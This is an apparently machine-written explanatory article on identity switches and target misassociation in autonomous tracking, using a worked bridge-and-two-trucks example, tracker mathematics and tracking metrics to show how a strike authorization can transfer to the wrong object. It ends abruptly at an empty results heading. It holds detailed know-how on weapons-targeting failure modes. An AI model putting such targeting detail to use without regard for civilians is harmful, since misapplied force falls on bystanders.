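# Target misassociation and identity switches in autonomous tracking, and what they do to human control

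## What the human authorizes and what the tracker follows

Target misassociation is an error in which a tracking system, or a person working with one, attaches a sighting, label or report to the wrong object. In one form, the identity switch, the software record following one object starts following another but keeps the same number, which makes the error especially hard to notice. Armed forces use these records, called tracks, to follow vehicles, aircraft and people with cameras and radar. Once a commander has approved force or surveillance against an object, the approval stays attached to the track, so it transfers to another object if the track does.

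Suppose a drone operator is watching two pickup trucks of the same make and colour on a country road. Intelligence ties one of them to a rocket crew. The operator studies that truck and selects it on the screen, and a commander authorizes a strike on it. The software draws a marker around the truck and follows it. Both trucks then pass out of view under a bridge, where one overtakes the other. When they come out, the marker is on the wrong truck. The marker has the same colour and number as before and still shows an approved target, although nobody decided to strike this second truck.

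In *Detector-Integrated Multi-Cue Association for Occlusion-Aware UAV Multi-Object Tracking*, Chou, Bui and colleagues (2026) show drone video in which a conventional tracker follows two cars correctly up to a bridge and mixes them up on the far side. Vehicles seen from the air often cover only tens of pixels, they look alike, and bridges, trees and buildings keep hiding them. The work concerns ordinary traffic, and a military sensor may do better or worse. But any system that follows objects by linking one sighting to the next depends on the step that fails here.

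### Sightings, tracks and numbers

A camera or radar produces detections, each reporting that something is at a given place at a given moment. Software compares each new batch of detections with its existing tracks and assigns each detection to one of them, a step called data association. A track is the resulting record, and the track number identifies that record. Unlike a licence plate, a track number is attached to the record rather than to the car, so the car it refers to can change.

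In the system that Chou and colleagues built, a confident detection that fits no existing track starts a tentative one. The software confirms the track after three successful matches in a row and deletes it if it misses one before then. When a confirmed track loses its object, the software keeps the track open and predicts the object's position by assuming that its speed and direction stay the same. It ends the track after thirty missed frames in a row.

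Holding the track open lets a tracker follow a truck under a bridge, but it also makes the switch possible. While both trucks are hidden, the software has two open tracks and no detections to assign to them. When the trucks reappear, it matches detections to tracks using a score based on position, overlap and appearance. When two similar trucks are close together, the wrong pairing can score higher. Chou and colleagues regard a wrong match between similar neighbours as worse than a missed match, and they set their acceptance threshold accordingly.

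A missed match instead causes the operator to lose the target. If a truck reappears too far from its predicted position, the tracker may treat it as a new object and give it a new number. The approved track then has no object, and the software eventually deletes it. The operator has a fair chance of noticing, because the marker has disappeared or is over empty road.

The research literature uses "identity switch" both when a target gets a new track number and when its old number moves to another object. *Calibrating Track-Query Updates at Test Time for Multi-Object Tracking* (2026) gives the usual definition, that a switch occurs when the tracker assigns a different track number to the same real target. But a human's approval is attached to the number, so what matters for an authorization is whether that number still refers to the same object. Sometimes both changes happen together. *SAMOFT*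 (2026), a paper on a tracker that uses pixel-level motion, shows a video in which the people numbered 6 and 8 trade numbers, and another in which heavy overlap sets off a cascade of switches. When an object only gets a fresh number, the event still meets the research definition, but the approval does not move to another object. Published counts of identity switches therefore mix cases in which an operator would lose the target with cases in which the operator would be given a different one.

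The counts also leave out how long the error lasts. *FC-Track* (2026) measures this separately, as the number of consecutive frames for which a tracker stays on the wrong identity before it recovers or the track ends. For a weapon, this figure may matter more than the count, because a switch does no damage if the tracker corrects it before anyone fires, but can't be undone if it persists until impact.

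### The chain of matches

An authorization does what the person meant only if the intended target, the designated object, the track and the object engaged all correspond to the same object. The intended target is the object that the intelligence and the decision are about, here the truck that the rocket crew uses. The designated object is the truck that the operator selected. The track is the record that the software keeps for it. The object engaged is the truck that the weapon hits.

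People and machines divide the work of keeping these matched. The operator matches the intended target to an object on the screen, and can take time over it and ask for a second opinion. The software repeatedly matches that object to its track without human input. Finally, the weapon matches the track to a physical object, using its own seeker or a position it receives. Since the matches run in series, one failure is enough to send the strike to the wrong place, and a correct match later in the series cannot repair it. If the operator selected the wrong truck, the weapon will go to that truck even if the tracking is perfect.

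According to Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, NATO doctrine requires tactical operators to obtain positive identification before they engage. They must determine, by eye or by other means, that the person or object they are about to attack is the validated target. How much this check catches depends on what they compare. An operator who sees that the marked truck is a pickup of the right make and colour, and reads the right track number, has confirmed a description and a number, both of which would be the same after a switch to a similar truck.

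### Five ways the chain breaks

The simplest failure comes at the start, when the intelligence is accurate and the tracking works but the operator designates a neighbouring object by mistake. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, a study for the American research organization CNA, describe such a case from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A pilot wrongly connected information about a threat with a location where there were civilians and friendly forces, then attacked it and caused casualties among both.

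In the bridge example, the designation was right and the track switched later. Lewis and Ilachinski, whose organization has analysed about 2,000 real incidents of civilian harm, list this kind of switch among the contributing causes. Surveillance follows a correctly identified combatant, then a civilian takes the combatant's place in the picture and nobody notices. They attribute this largely to a lack of continued scrutiny, because nobody checks again whether this is still the same vehicle or group of people. A crew following a car by eye can make the same mistake, but automation makes it harder to notice because a steady marker looks like evidence that someone, or something, has kept watch.

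The switch can also happen before the approval. Analysts may watch a truck for hours, see it collect rockets, and lose it for a moment in traffic. If the track resumes on another truck, the commander who then approves a strike is looking at the truck that the weapon will hit, but the grounds for hitting it come from watching the first truck.

A wrong label on a correct track produces a similar result. The software follows one object throughout, but a report about a second object ends up in its record. For example, an informant says that the northern truck carries rockets, and someone types the remark into the southern truck's track. Or an aircraft answers an electronic identity query, and the system files the answer under its neighbour. The report is true of the second object, its source is reliable, and the tracking is continuous, so checking the source and the tracking separately will not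 reveal that the report is attached to the wrong track.

Handover adds another point at which the target can be confused with something else. One operator or sensor passes the target to a second, which has to find the same object again from a position, a description or a track number. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a failure in which the person who takes over sees something else at a different location and mistakes it for the threat. This may happen even when the sender's track stays correct. In the bridge example, the drone could keep its marker on the right truck while the helicopter it has called in locks onto the one behind.

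A stored target record can become wrong even when the target does not move. Militaries keep files with the coordinates and descriptions of fixed sites, and may use them years after they were compiled. On 28 February 2026 an American missile struck an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed many children. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that officers at US Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that satellite images show it became separate from the base between 2013 and 2016, with a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. An analyst recorded the change in 2019, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the note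 was in a tool not linked to the official target database.

Accounts of Minab differ on how far software was to blame. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blames people and notes that reviewers who had the old information and did not compare new images with earlier ones had little reason to doubt the target. A later Chinese report of American coverage, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), lists excessive reliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old imagery among the causes that Pentagon investigators found. Some Central Command staff had expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting platform, to flag stale or inconsistent data. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it. The two accounts are compatible, since people failed to update the file and some of them assumed that a machine was checking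 it.

### Why this is a different error from misclassification

Misclassification means following the right object but describing it wrongly. Sari gives the example of a sensor that detects a vehicle that may be a rocket launcher or a lorry. If the system reports a launcher and the vehicle is a lorry, the person who approves the strike has the right object in view but a false belief about it. In the bridge example, the operator had correctly identified a truck that the rocket crew uses, but the strike goes to a different object, about which nobody had formed a judgment.

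Lewis and Ilachinski make nearly the same distinction. They divide misidentification into misperception, in which civilians seem threatening because of their appearance or behaviour, and misassociation, in which information about a real military target gets attached to civilians. They found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan. That figure is only an upper limit for misassociation, because it also includes misperception.

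The distinction makes no difference to the people in the second truck, which is a good reason to count the deaths from both errors together. The causes still need separate treatment, because the checks that catch one error tend to miss the other. Someone can catch a misclassification by examining the object more closely, with a sharper image, another angle or a better-trained classifier. None of these helps when the track switches between two pickups of the same make, because the classifier correctly reports "pickup" both before and after the bridge. To catch the switch, someone has to compare the object now with the object then, which takes a stored image, a distinguishing mark or an unbroken view from another sensor. A classifier does help when the two objects differ in kind, such as a truck and a motorcycle, so the switches it misses are the ones between lookalikes.

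The difference also affects human control, which usually relies on a person judging the target before force is used. If the target is misclassified, that person has a chance to notice the error, because the object and its classification are both on the screen. After an identity switch, even a careful and correct judgment based on good evidence is applied to a different object. More time to decide or a stricter standard of evidence at the moment of approval would not have saved the second truck, because someone needed to check the target again after the bridge.

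Minab is the most borderline case. It resembles a simple wrong description, since the missile hit the building at the coordinates in the file and the file listed that building as military. It differs because the error came from an old description that stayed in the file after the site had changed, not from someone looking at a school and mistaking it for a naval facility. The approval therefore relied on a judgment about something no longer there. A better image classifier would have helped only if someone had run it on a current image.

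### Choosing an object and choosing a category

All of this assumes that a person picked out one particular truck. Many weapons work that way, and US policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. With other weapons, the operator sets only a category, such as a type of enemy radar, and an area, and the weapon finds and selects the individual target. Sari gives the example of the Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition that flies over an area, compares the radar emissions it picks up with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without further human confirmation. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organization PAX, stress that because sensor input triggers the attack, the user does not know exactly what the weapon will strike, or where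 or when.

An identity switch causes a different problem in each of the two designs. Where a person chose the truck, the authorization covered only that truck, so it does not apply once the tracker switches to another. This is true even if the second truck might also have been a lawful target, because nobody had established that it was.

Where a person authorized only a category of target, an identity switch cannot override a human choice of a particular object. The vulnerable interval is also shorter, running from the moment the machine picks an object to the moment of impact. Suppose a weapon is authorized to attack rocket launchers in a valley, finds one, checks it against the profile and dives. If its track slips onto a second launcher on the way down, the strike is still within what the operator allowed, but if it slips onto a lorry, the weapon hits something that neither the operator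 nor the machine checked. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target applies to the specific object the attacker is about to strike and includes individuation, which means confirming that this object is the one that was verified. On that view, the interval matters even for a weapon with a wide mandate.

The distinction already matters in diplomacy. States have met at the United Nations since 2014 to discuss rules for lethal autonomous weapons, and the draft text of June 2026, which Sari quotes, excludes from its definition any system for which the personnel involved determine "the specific target or group of targets". The exclusion makes sense if the weapon stays on the target the person chose until impact. In the bridge example, a person determined the specific target, so the weapon would fall outside the definition even though the matching software determined which truck was hit.

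Some weapons fall between the two designs. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2021) describes munitions that release several smaller guided munitions over a group of targets that a human has selected. Each smaller munition then picks its own target within the group. If it switches from one vehicle in the group to another, it is still within the human's authorization, but if it switches to a bus passing beside the group, it is not. When the human authorizes a broader group, more switches stay within the authorization, but the human has less say over what each munition will hit.

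## How a tracker decides which object is which

For every video frame or radar sweep, a tracker predicts where each tracked object should be, pairs the predictions with the new detections, and updates its list of tracks. An identity switch can happen even when every step works as designed. In the bridge example, the software can move the approved marker to the wrong truck because that truck fits the available information better.

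### One update cycle

For each track, the software stores an estimate of the object's position and velocity and a measure of how far off that estimate may be. Many trackers compute both with a Kalman filter, a standard method that projects the object forward from its last known motion and corrects the projection when a detection arrives. While the object is out of sight, no corrections arrive, so the uncertainty grows. *Distributed MHT and Extensions* (Coraluppi, 2024), a lecture on surveillance tracking, gives the usual model, in which an object holds a nearly constant velocity with small random changes. These changes add a term to the position variance that grows with the cube of the elapsed time, so doubling the time out of sight multiplies that term by eight.

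The software then discards pairings that are physically implausible, a step called gating. A distance in metres is a poor test for this. A miss of 5 m is large for a truck that the camera saw a moment ago and small for one that has spent ten seconds under a bridge. Trackers therefore divide the miss by the uncertainty, which gives the normalized distance, also called the Mahalanobis distance. *MOTLEE* (2023), a paper on teams of robots that track objects together, uses the standard form:

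d² = (z − Hx)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − Hx), where S = HPHᵀ + R

Here z is the detection and x is the track's predicted state. H picks out the parts of that state that the sensor can measure, so z − Hx is the miss. P is the uncertainty of the prediction, R is the sensor's own measurement error, and S combines them. For position along a single road the formula shrinks to

d² = (detected position − predicted position)² / σ²

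where σ is the combined standard deviation. A detection two standard deviations from the prediction has a squared distance of 4, whatever that is in metres.

Wojke, Bewley and Paulus (2017), in *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric*, set the gate of their pedestrian tracker, DeepSORT, so that 95% of correct pairings should pass. The limit is a squared distance of 9.49 for the four numbers that describe a box on the screen, and would be 3.84 for a single number, such as position along a road. Even when the motion model is right, such a gate rejects about one correct pairing in twenty.

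Each pair that passes gets a mismatch score, which may be the normalized distance alone or may also include appearance. DeepSORT runs the image of each detected person through a neural network that outputs a list of 128 numbers. The network is trained so that two images of the same person give similar lists. The tracker keeps the last hundred lists for each track and measures the distance from the new list to the closest of them. The total score is a weighted sum of the motion and appearance distances.

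Once the table holds a mismatch score for each pairing of track and detection, the software looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total score. Each track can get at most one detection, and each detection can go to at most one track. The Hungarian algorithm, a classic method for such problems, finds the exact answer fast enough for live video. Because tracks can't share a detection, a mistake on one track tends to cause another. If truck A's track takes truck B's detection, B's track must take A's detection or get none.

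The cycle ends with deciding whether to start, hold or delete tracks, and the rules for this vary. Wojke and colleagues drop a new track unless it has a match in each of its first three frames. Coraluppi describes a looser common rule, which requires M detections in N scans and deletes the track after K misses or a fixed time. People choose these numbers. The newest designs learn detection and matching together from data, but they still typically start and delete tracks by hand-set limits on age or confidence, according to *Beyond the Survey* (Ma, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of trackers published between 2016 and 2025.

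### The bridge in numbers

Suppose truck A is the approved target and truck B is its lookalike. Both are driving along a straight road, and B is ahead before they reach a bridge that hides them from view. The tracker measures their positions in metres from the far edge of the bridge. When the trucks reappear, it predicts A at 10 m and B at 16 m, each with a standard deviation of 4 m after the occlusion. The camera detects one truck at 12.6 m and another at 15 m. A sped up and overtook B while they were out of sight, so the truck at 15 m is A and the truck at 12.6 m is B.

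The gate rules out none of the four possible pairs. The largest miss, between A's prediction and the detection at 15 m, has a squared normalized distance of 1.56, well under the threshold of 3.84, so both complete pairings remain possible.

| Pairing | Cost for A's track | Cost for B's track | Total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order kept (wrong) | (2.6/4)² = 0.4225 | (1/4)² = 0.0625 | 0.485 | 71% |
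| A overtook B (true) | (5/4)² = 1.5625 | (3.4/4)² = 0.7225 | 2.285 | 29% |

Costs can be turned into probabilities by assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution. The likelihood of each pairing is then proportional to e raised to minus half its cost, which gives 0.785 if the objects kept their order and 0.319 if one overtook the other. If the tracker treats both as equally likely beforehand, dividing each figure by their sum gives probabilities of 71% and 29%.

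An assignment algorithm picks the pairing with the lower total. Here it attaches A's number to the truck at 12.6 m, which is actually B, and the screen shows the approved marker there. The 29% risk of error does not appear anywhere. If the model is accurate and the same readings came up a hundred times, the tracker would make the same choice each time and be wrong in about 29 of them.

With equal uncertainties, the odds in favour of keeping the order depend on three quantities:

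odds = e^(gap between predictions × gap between detections / σ²) = e^(6 × 2.4 / 16) ≈ 2.5

The exponent is never negative, so a tracker with equal priors and only position as evidence will never select a pairing in which one object overtakes another unless its predictions already included the overtaking. Reducing the prediction's uncertainty does not fix this. If σ were 2 m instead of 4 m, the squared distance between A's predicted and real positions would be 6.25, and the gate would reject the true pairing before the software compared any totals.

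Other evidence could reverse the result if it favoured the overtaking by more than about 2.5 to 1. A dent or a load of timber on one pickup could easily do that. If both pickups are clean and of the same make and colour, their appearance gives odds close to even, so the tracker decides by position.

### Conditions that make a wrong match more likely

A tracker can confuse two objects that come close together even when nothing blocks its view. *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (Kropfreiter, Meyer and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the simplest case, in which two stationary targets on a line are measured with random error. A tracker that must commit to one pairing always assigns the higher measurement to the target it estimates to be higher. When errors reverse the order of the measurements, the tracker pairs them wrongly and places the targets too far apart. By the paper's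 formula, two targets separated by half a standard deviation of the measurement error appear, on average, about 1.2 standard deviations apart. The same bias affects moving targets. Where two paths cross, the estimated tracks tend to "bounce" off each other instead of crossing, and when they do, each object ends up with the other's track number.

How long an object is hidden matters more than whether it is hidden at all. In the video that Chou and colleagues analyse, four vehicles kept their numbers after a tree, a van, a traffic-light board or a toll-station roof hid them, but a vehicle hidden for 50 frames came back with a new one. If the trucks in the bridge example stayed hidden for twice as long, and all the uncertainty came from the cubic term, the standard deviation would rise from 4 m to about 11 m. The same gaps between the trucks would then give odds of 53 to 47, so position would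 barely help to tell them apart. In Coraluppi's simulations with large gaps in sensor coverage, the chance of a correct match fell to roughly 1/N for N targets, no better than random guessing, even with a principled method for scoring rival pairings. Building a flight plan or learned traffic pattern into the prediction kept the uncertainty bounded and made reacquisition accurate. This would help less with two trucks on the same road, because both fit the same pattern.

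At a low frame rate, objects move farther unseen between images, as they would during a brief occlusion. A truck at 15 m/s moves half a metre between frames at 30 frames per second, but 7.5 m at two frames per second. That is longer than a pickup, so the truck's new box may not overlap its old one, and a truck behind may now occupy the space the first truck has just left. A tracker that scores pairs of boxes by overlap would then favour the wrong truck.

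Camera motion makes the predictions less accurate. When a drone turns or its operator zooms in, everything on the screen jumps, even parked cars. Wojke and colleagues found that unmodelled camera motion made the normalized distance unreliable during occlusions, so for such footage they removed motion from the score and used it only for the gate. Xie, Ide and colleagues at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin met the same problem in *Multi-Object Tracking with Deep Learning Ensemble for Unmanned Aerial System Applications* (2021). They consider a standard Kalman filter good enough for simulations or a fixed camera but unreliable on a real aircraft. Their test footage, from a fixed-wing drone, shows three people walking through a field and two running by a road. Some look very similar, and some leave the picture for about ten frames before returning.

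Small images weaken both kinds of evidence. A vehicle that covers a few dozen pixels has no visible dent or number plate, and a position error of one or two pixels is large compared with its size. If two vehicles come close enough, the sensor may merge them into a single detection. Most trackers assume that each detection comes from at most one object, so they assign the merged detection to one track and treat the other vehicle as undetected.

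Ordinary missed detections can have the same effect. Suppose the camera sees only the truck at 12.6 m when the trucks leave the bridge, because a sign covers the other. The tracker would assign it to A's track, which has a mismatch score of 0.42, against 0.72 for B's track, and the switch would be complete before the second truck came into view. This may be part of why Ma and colleagues find that the detector matters more than the matching method. In their tests, better detectors improved tracking results by more than 10%, and better matching by less than 5%. When they fed eight different trackers the same detections, the results were nearly identical, and SORT, a 2016 tracker that uses only position and overlap, sometimes matched or beat later designs. Their tests used pedestrians, dancers and athletes rather than vehicles seen from the air. They also measured overall tracking scores, on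 which a rare switch between two lookalikes has little effect.

### How a lost track comes back on another object

Deleting a lost track is safer than letting its number move to another object, but a tracker that deletes tracks too readily is of little use in a city. *Tracking the Unseen* (2026), a paper on long occlusions, reports that older trackers end tracks too early because they have no memory of appearance. It finds that newer designs with such a memory keep tracks longer but still have difficulty preserving identity through long and complete occlusions.

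Waiting longer also carries a risk, because the gate widens as the uncertainty of a held track grows. In the bridge example, the 95% gate extends about 8 m to either side of the predicted position, and about 22 m after twice the time out of sight. If the approved truck has turned off the road under the bridge, the tracker can assign its number to any other vehicle inside that range.

The normalized distance adds to the problem, because dividing by a large uncertainty makes every detection look close. Suppose a detection lies 2 m from a fresh track with a standard deviation of 2 m, and 6 m from a stale one with a standard deviation of 8 m. The squared distances are 1 and 0.56, so the detection is assigned to the stale track, even though that track is three times as far away. Wojke and colleagues noticed this effect and matched recently seen tracks first. Another remedy is to score pairs by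 their full likelihood, which penalizes large uncertainty and would favour the fresh track in this example. *A Complete Derivation Of The Association Log-Likelihood Distance For Multi-Object Tracking* (Altendorfer and Wirkert, 2015) reports simulations in which the likelihood score performed better on average than the normalized distance.

The software can also restore a number after dropping its track. Some systems store the appearance of lost objects and compare each new detection with that archive. If the resemblance is strong enough, the system assigns the old number to the new detection, a form of re-identification. This restores the right number when the same truck drives back into view, but if a lookalike arrives first, the system assigns the number to a vehicle that nobody approved. By then, position does little to check the match, because the truck could have gone almost anywhere.

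Once a track has switched, the tracker starts updating its stored appearance to match the new object. *SAMOFT* describes the common practice of blending each newly matched image into the stored appearance. If every match replaces a tenth of the stored description, the original truck's appearance makes up only about 4% of it after 30 frames, or one second of ordinary video. DeepSORT's gallery of the last hundred images would contain only the wrong vehicle after little more than three seconds. The tracker would then score the wrong vehicle as the better match on appearance, even if the approved truck drove past again.

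### What happens to the losing pairing

Trackers differ in what they do with the 29%. The oldest approach discards it. *Tracking in Clutter With Nearest Neighbor Filters* (Li and Bar-Shalom, 1996) describes a method then in wide use, which takes the detection closest to the prediction and treats it "as if it were the true one". Trackers that assign all the detections at once, such as SORT and DeepSORT, avoid giving one detection to two tracks, but they also discard the 29%. *Target Tracking Le 5* (Hendeby and Karlsson, 2019), lecture notes from Linköping University in Sweden, calls this a hard decision. The track's position, speed and uncertainty then all depend on the chosen pairing, and the record doesn't distinguish a 71% match from a 99.9% match.

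A soft decision averages over the possible pairings instead. *Tracking in a Cluttered Environment With Probabilistic Data Association* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1975) introduced the idea for a single target among false detections. *PKF* (2024), which adapts the method to video, explains that running a separate filter for each target can make two tracks follow the same object. Joint probabilistic data association, developed in the early 1980s, prevents this by weighing all tracks and detections together.

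In the bridge example, the joint method moves A's track towards 13.3 m, a blend of 71% of the detection at 12.6 m and 29% of the detection at 15 m. B's track moves towards 14.3 m. If the camera is precise enough for the tracks to nearly reach these positions, they end up about 1 m apart, although the trucks are 2.4 m apart, and neither marker is on a truck. Kropfreiter and colleagues call this coalescence. They point out that if two tracks have identical predictions, the method gives them identical updates. When the trucks later drive apart, the tracks no longer hold any information about which truck was approved. Guibas adds in *The Identity Management Problem* that the method cannot correct a wrong association afterwards.

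Some of the doubt survives as extra uncertainty in the position. *Causal neural set filtering for online multi-target tracking* (2026) uses a neural network to help weigh the pairings, then combines them into a single estimate for each track and increases that estimate's uncertainty to cover their disagreement. For the two trucks, the disagreement amounts to a standard deviation of about 1.1 m. A person or weapon reading this record would get a slightly less certain position, with no indication that the extra uncertainty came from a 71 to 29 split between two vehicles.

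Multiple-hypothesis tracking keeps both pairings under consideration. Donald Reid published the method in 1979, and Chong, Mori and Reid look back on it in the Journal of Advances in Information Fusion's *Special Issue on Multiple-Hypothesis Tracking* (2019). A hypothesis is a complete account of which detections came from which object. The tracker carries several hypotheses forward and updates their probabilities as new data arrive. Suppose that ten seconds after the bridge, a clearer image shows a dented roof on the truck at the front, and that this is five times as likely if A overtook B as if it did not. The probability of the true hypothesis rises from 29% to 67%, which makes it the most probable one, and the tracker corrects the error. Coraluppi calls multiple-hypothesis tracking the leading operational approach, and Chong, Mori and Reid list its uses in defence, including ground surveillance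 and airborne video.

But the delay only helps if something later tells the trucks apart. The number of hypotheses grows so quickly that the software has to prune them, usually by dropping the improbable ones and forcing a decision on anything older than a set number of frames. If the dent comes into view after that, the tracker has already discarded the hypothesis that one truck overtook the other. If the two trucks look the same from every angle, such evidence may never arrive, and the tracker eventually settles on the 71% hypothesis.

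A tracker may also keep rival pairings in memory without showing them to the operator. According to Chong, Mori and Reid, systems usually display only the best hypothesis, partly because finding the alternatives takes extra work. When the best hypothesis changes, the tracks on the screen can jump, which they call hypothesis hopping and describe as very disconcerting to the operator. One remedy is to delay the display until the tracks are stable. This has a drawback when a target has been authorized, because the jump is the only visible sign that the software has reassigned the approved number to a different truck.

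Guibas describes a way to record uncertainty about identity separately from position. The tracker follows the trucks as two well-defined objects and keeps a table of the probabilities that each one is A or B. After the bridge, the truck at 12.6 m would have a 71% probability of being A and a 29% probability of being B, and the truck at 15 m the reverse. Evidence about either truck updates both rows. If a roadside camera later identified the rear truck as B, the table would show that the front truck was A, even if that truck were miles away by then. For ten vehicles, the table needs only 100 entries, although there are about 3.6 million ways to match ten vehicles with ten identities. However, the table loses some of the connections between identities, and a single piece of evidence may require changes throughout it.

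Of these methods, this record comes closest to what an authorization requires, because it can give the probability that the marked object is the approved one. *Identity Management in Multi-Target Tracking*, a related IEEE AESS talk abstract, describes combining soft association with a "risk-sensitive performance objective". Such an objective could, for instance, penalize a swap between a target and a bystander far more heavily than a lost track.

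Appearance matching adds evidence but usually passes the result to the same one-to-one assignment, so it does not by itself preserve the rival pairing. Its benefit depends on how distinctive the objects are. *Tracking the Unseen* notes that early appearance methods performed much worse when targets looked alike, which is when a tracker most needs them. *Polycepta* (2026) predicts how each object should look next from everything seen of it so far. It reports fewer identity switches on street scenes with cars and pedestrians, but its predictions for two identical trucks would still be similar.

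### Trackers of 2025 and 2026

Recent trackers learn more of the matching from data, but many still end in a hard decision. In *Track-Detection Link Prediction for Learned Association in Multi-Object Tracking*, Adžemović (2025) replaces hand-written cost formulas with a network trained to predict which detection continues each track. The tracker still makes a one-to-one assignment in every frame and discards the scores of the pairs it rejects. *DMTrack* (2025), designed for drone video, replaces the constant-velocity prediction with a learned one and includes its uncertainty in the matching score. On a road where trucks often overtake, a learned motion model might give the correct pairing a better chance than the Kalman filter did.

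End-to-end trackers merge detection and matching in one network. They carry each object forward as a track query, a list of numbers that represents the object and that the network uses to find it in the next frame. In *DETRAM* (2026), which follows people and reconstructs their body shapes, the queries for known people and for new detections exchange information inside the network. The network does not have to produce a table of costs from which an engineer could read off 71% and 29%, so Ma and colleagues list reduced interpretability among the drawbacks of end-to-end trackers. These trackers also have trouble with objects that look alike. *From Detection to Association* (2025) found that they describe different objects in overly similar terms because they build on models trained only to detect. A model trained to detect trucks learns what trucks have in common, which does not help a tracker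 tell one truck from another.

Two trackers from late 2026 take into account how close the rival pairings are. *ARC-SORT* (2026) measures the margin between them, which in the bridge example is the difference between 0.485 and 2.285. When the margin is small, it delays committing to a pairing and can swap the two identities back if later frames favour the alternative. This takes less than a millisecond, so computing power is hardly a reason to ignore a near tie. The paper also reports that a hard gate based on normalized distance made matching worse at every threshold tested, and the tracker instead uses the uncertainty to widen the search area.

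*HIVE-ECIA* (2026) compares the candidate identities for a detection on low-resolution images, with "none of these" as one of the options. It then calculates how far the leading candidate is ahead and how evenly the probability is spread. The spread is scored from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even split, and a split of 71 to 29 scores 0.87. If the probabilities are close and the leading candidate is still plausible, the system requests a high-resolution image before it settles the match. The request goes to a store of better images rather than to a person, and the aim is to save bandwidth. But the same calculation could equally well trigger a question to whoever approved the target.

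## How often identities switch and how the errors are measured

Researchers measure tracking errors on video in which people have marked the true position and identity of every object in every frame. They run a tracker on the video and compare its boxes and track numbers with the marked ones. They usually report the number of identity switches and up to three scores (MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA). The same mistake can produce scores ranging from nearly perfect to poor, and none of them gives the probability that an approved track number is still on the approved truck.

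### One swap, four measures

Suppose two trucks are in view for 1,000 frames. The tracker detects both in every frame and places its boxes exactly, but halfway through it swaps their ID numbers. For the last 500 frames, the approved number is on the wrong truck.

An evaluator counts switches by going through each real object's detections and adding one whenever the object's track number changes. Each truck changes number once, so the count is 2.

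MOTA, short for multiple object tracking accuracy, combines the switches with the detection errors:

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false detections + switches) / marked boxes

A marked box is one object in one frame. There are 2,000 of them here, so MOTA is 1 − 2/2,000 = 0.999.

IDF1 allows each object only one correct track for the whole video. The evaluator pairs objects with tracks so that they agree as often as possible, then calculates

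IDF1 = 2 × IDTP / (2 × IDTP + IDFP + IDFN)

IDTP is the number of boxes on which a paired object and track match, IDFP is the number of tracker boxes left over, and IDFN is the number of marked boxes left over. Whichever way the evaluator pairs the trucks with the tracks, each pair matches for only 500 frames, so IDTP, IDFP and IDFN are each 1,000 and IDF1 is 0.5.

Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, introduced higher order tracking accuracy to give detection and association equal weight:

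HOTA = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA, the detection accuracy, is the number of correct detections divided by the sum of correct, missed and false ones. Here it is 1. AssA, the association accuracy, is an average over all correct detections. For each one, the evaluator compares its object with its track over the whole video:

A = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

For a detection from the first half, when the approved truck still has number 7, TPA is the count of frames in which the truck has that number. FNA is the count in which the truck has another number or none, and FPA is the count in which number 7 is on something else. Each is 500, so A is 1/3. Every other detection gives the same result, so AssA is 1/3 and HOTA is √(1/3), or about 0.58. On real video, the evaluator repeats the calculation at 19 thresholds for how closely a box must fit and averages the results.

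The swap looks different beside two other things that could happen at the halfway point.

| Halfway through | Switches | MOTA | IDF1 | HOTA | Association precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trucks trade numbers | 2 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.5 |
| Both trucks get new numbers | 2 | 0.999 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Both trucks leave, and two new arrivals get their numbers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

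If the trucks get new numbers, the operator loses the approved truck. If they trade numbers, or their numbers pass to two other trucks, the approved number ends up on the wrong truck. The switch count and MOTA don't distinguish a trade from a renumbering, and the last case gets a perfect score because the evaluator checks only whether an object has changed number, and none of the four trucks has. Luiten and colleagues call this last case an ID transfer and warn that a developer could exploit the gap by joining the tracks of different objects.

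Association precision, in the last column, comes closest to what an authorization needs. It averages TPA / (TPA + FPA), so it falls when a number is on more than one object but not when an object merely gets a new number. Luiten and colleagues also describe a version of HOTA that lets users weight the two errors differently. A military buyer could set the weight of FNA to zero, so that new numbers would not lower the score and transferred ones would count in full. Recent comparisons usually report association accuracy instead, which falls in all three cases.

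### Why a high score can hide the error

MOTA is the oldest of the three scores and mostly measures detection. Luiten and colleagues found that detection errors outnumbered identity switches by about 99 to 1 on average among the ten best trackers on MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrians in streets. Across 175 trackers, detection errors alone explained more than 99% of the variation in MOTA.

MOTA also penalizes a tracker for correcting a switch. If the two trucks got their original numbers back after ten frames, the switch count would rise from 2 to 4 and MOTA would fall from 0.999 to 0.998, while IDF1 and HOTA would both rise to about 0.99. The same single switch also lowers MOTA ten times as much at 4 frames per second as at 40.

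In *Understanding Identity Continuity in Thermal Video through Scene-Level Consistency*, Sun, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested trackers on thermal video of pedestrians at city intersections, filmed at 10 frames per second. OC-SORT, a tracker that relies on motion and overlap, scored 90.7% on MOTA but 56.9% on IDF1. It found nearly all the pedestrians but often gave them the wrong ID number. SORT, a simpler tracker, scored 98.4% on MOTA and 82.3% on IDF1.

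Scores that give more weight to identity can also hide the error, because they average over every object in view. If the two trucks share the scene with 98 other vehicles, all tracked correctly, HOTA rises from 0.58 to 0.99. The approved number is still on the wrong truck for half the video.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

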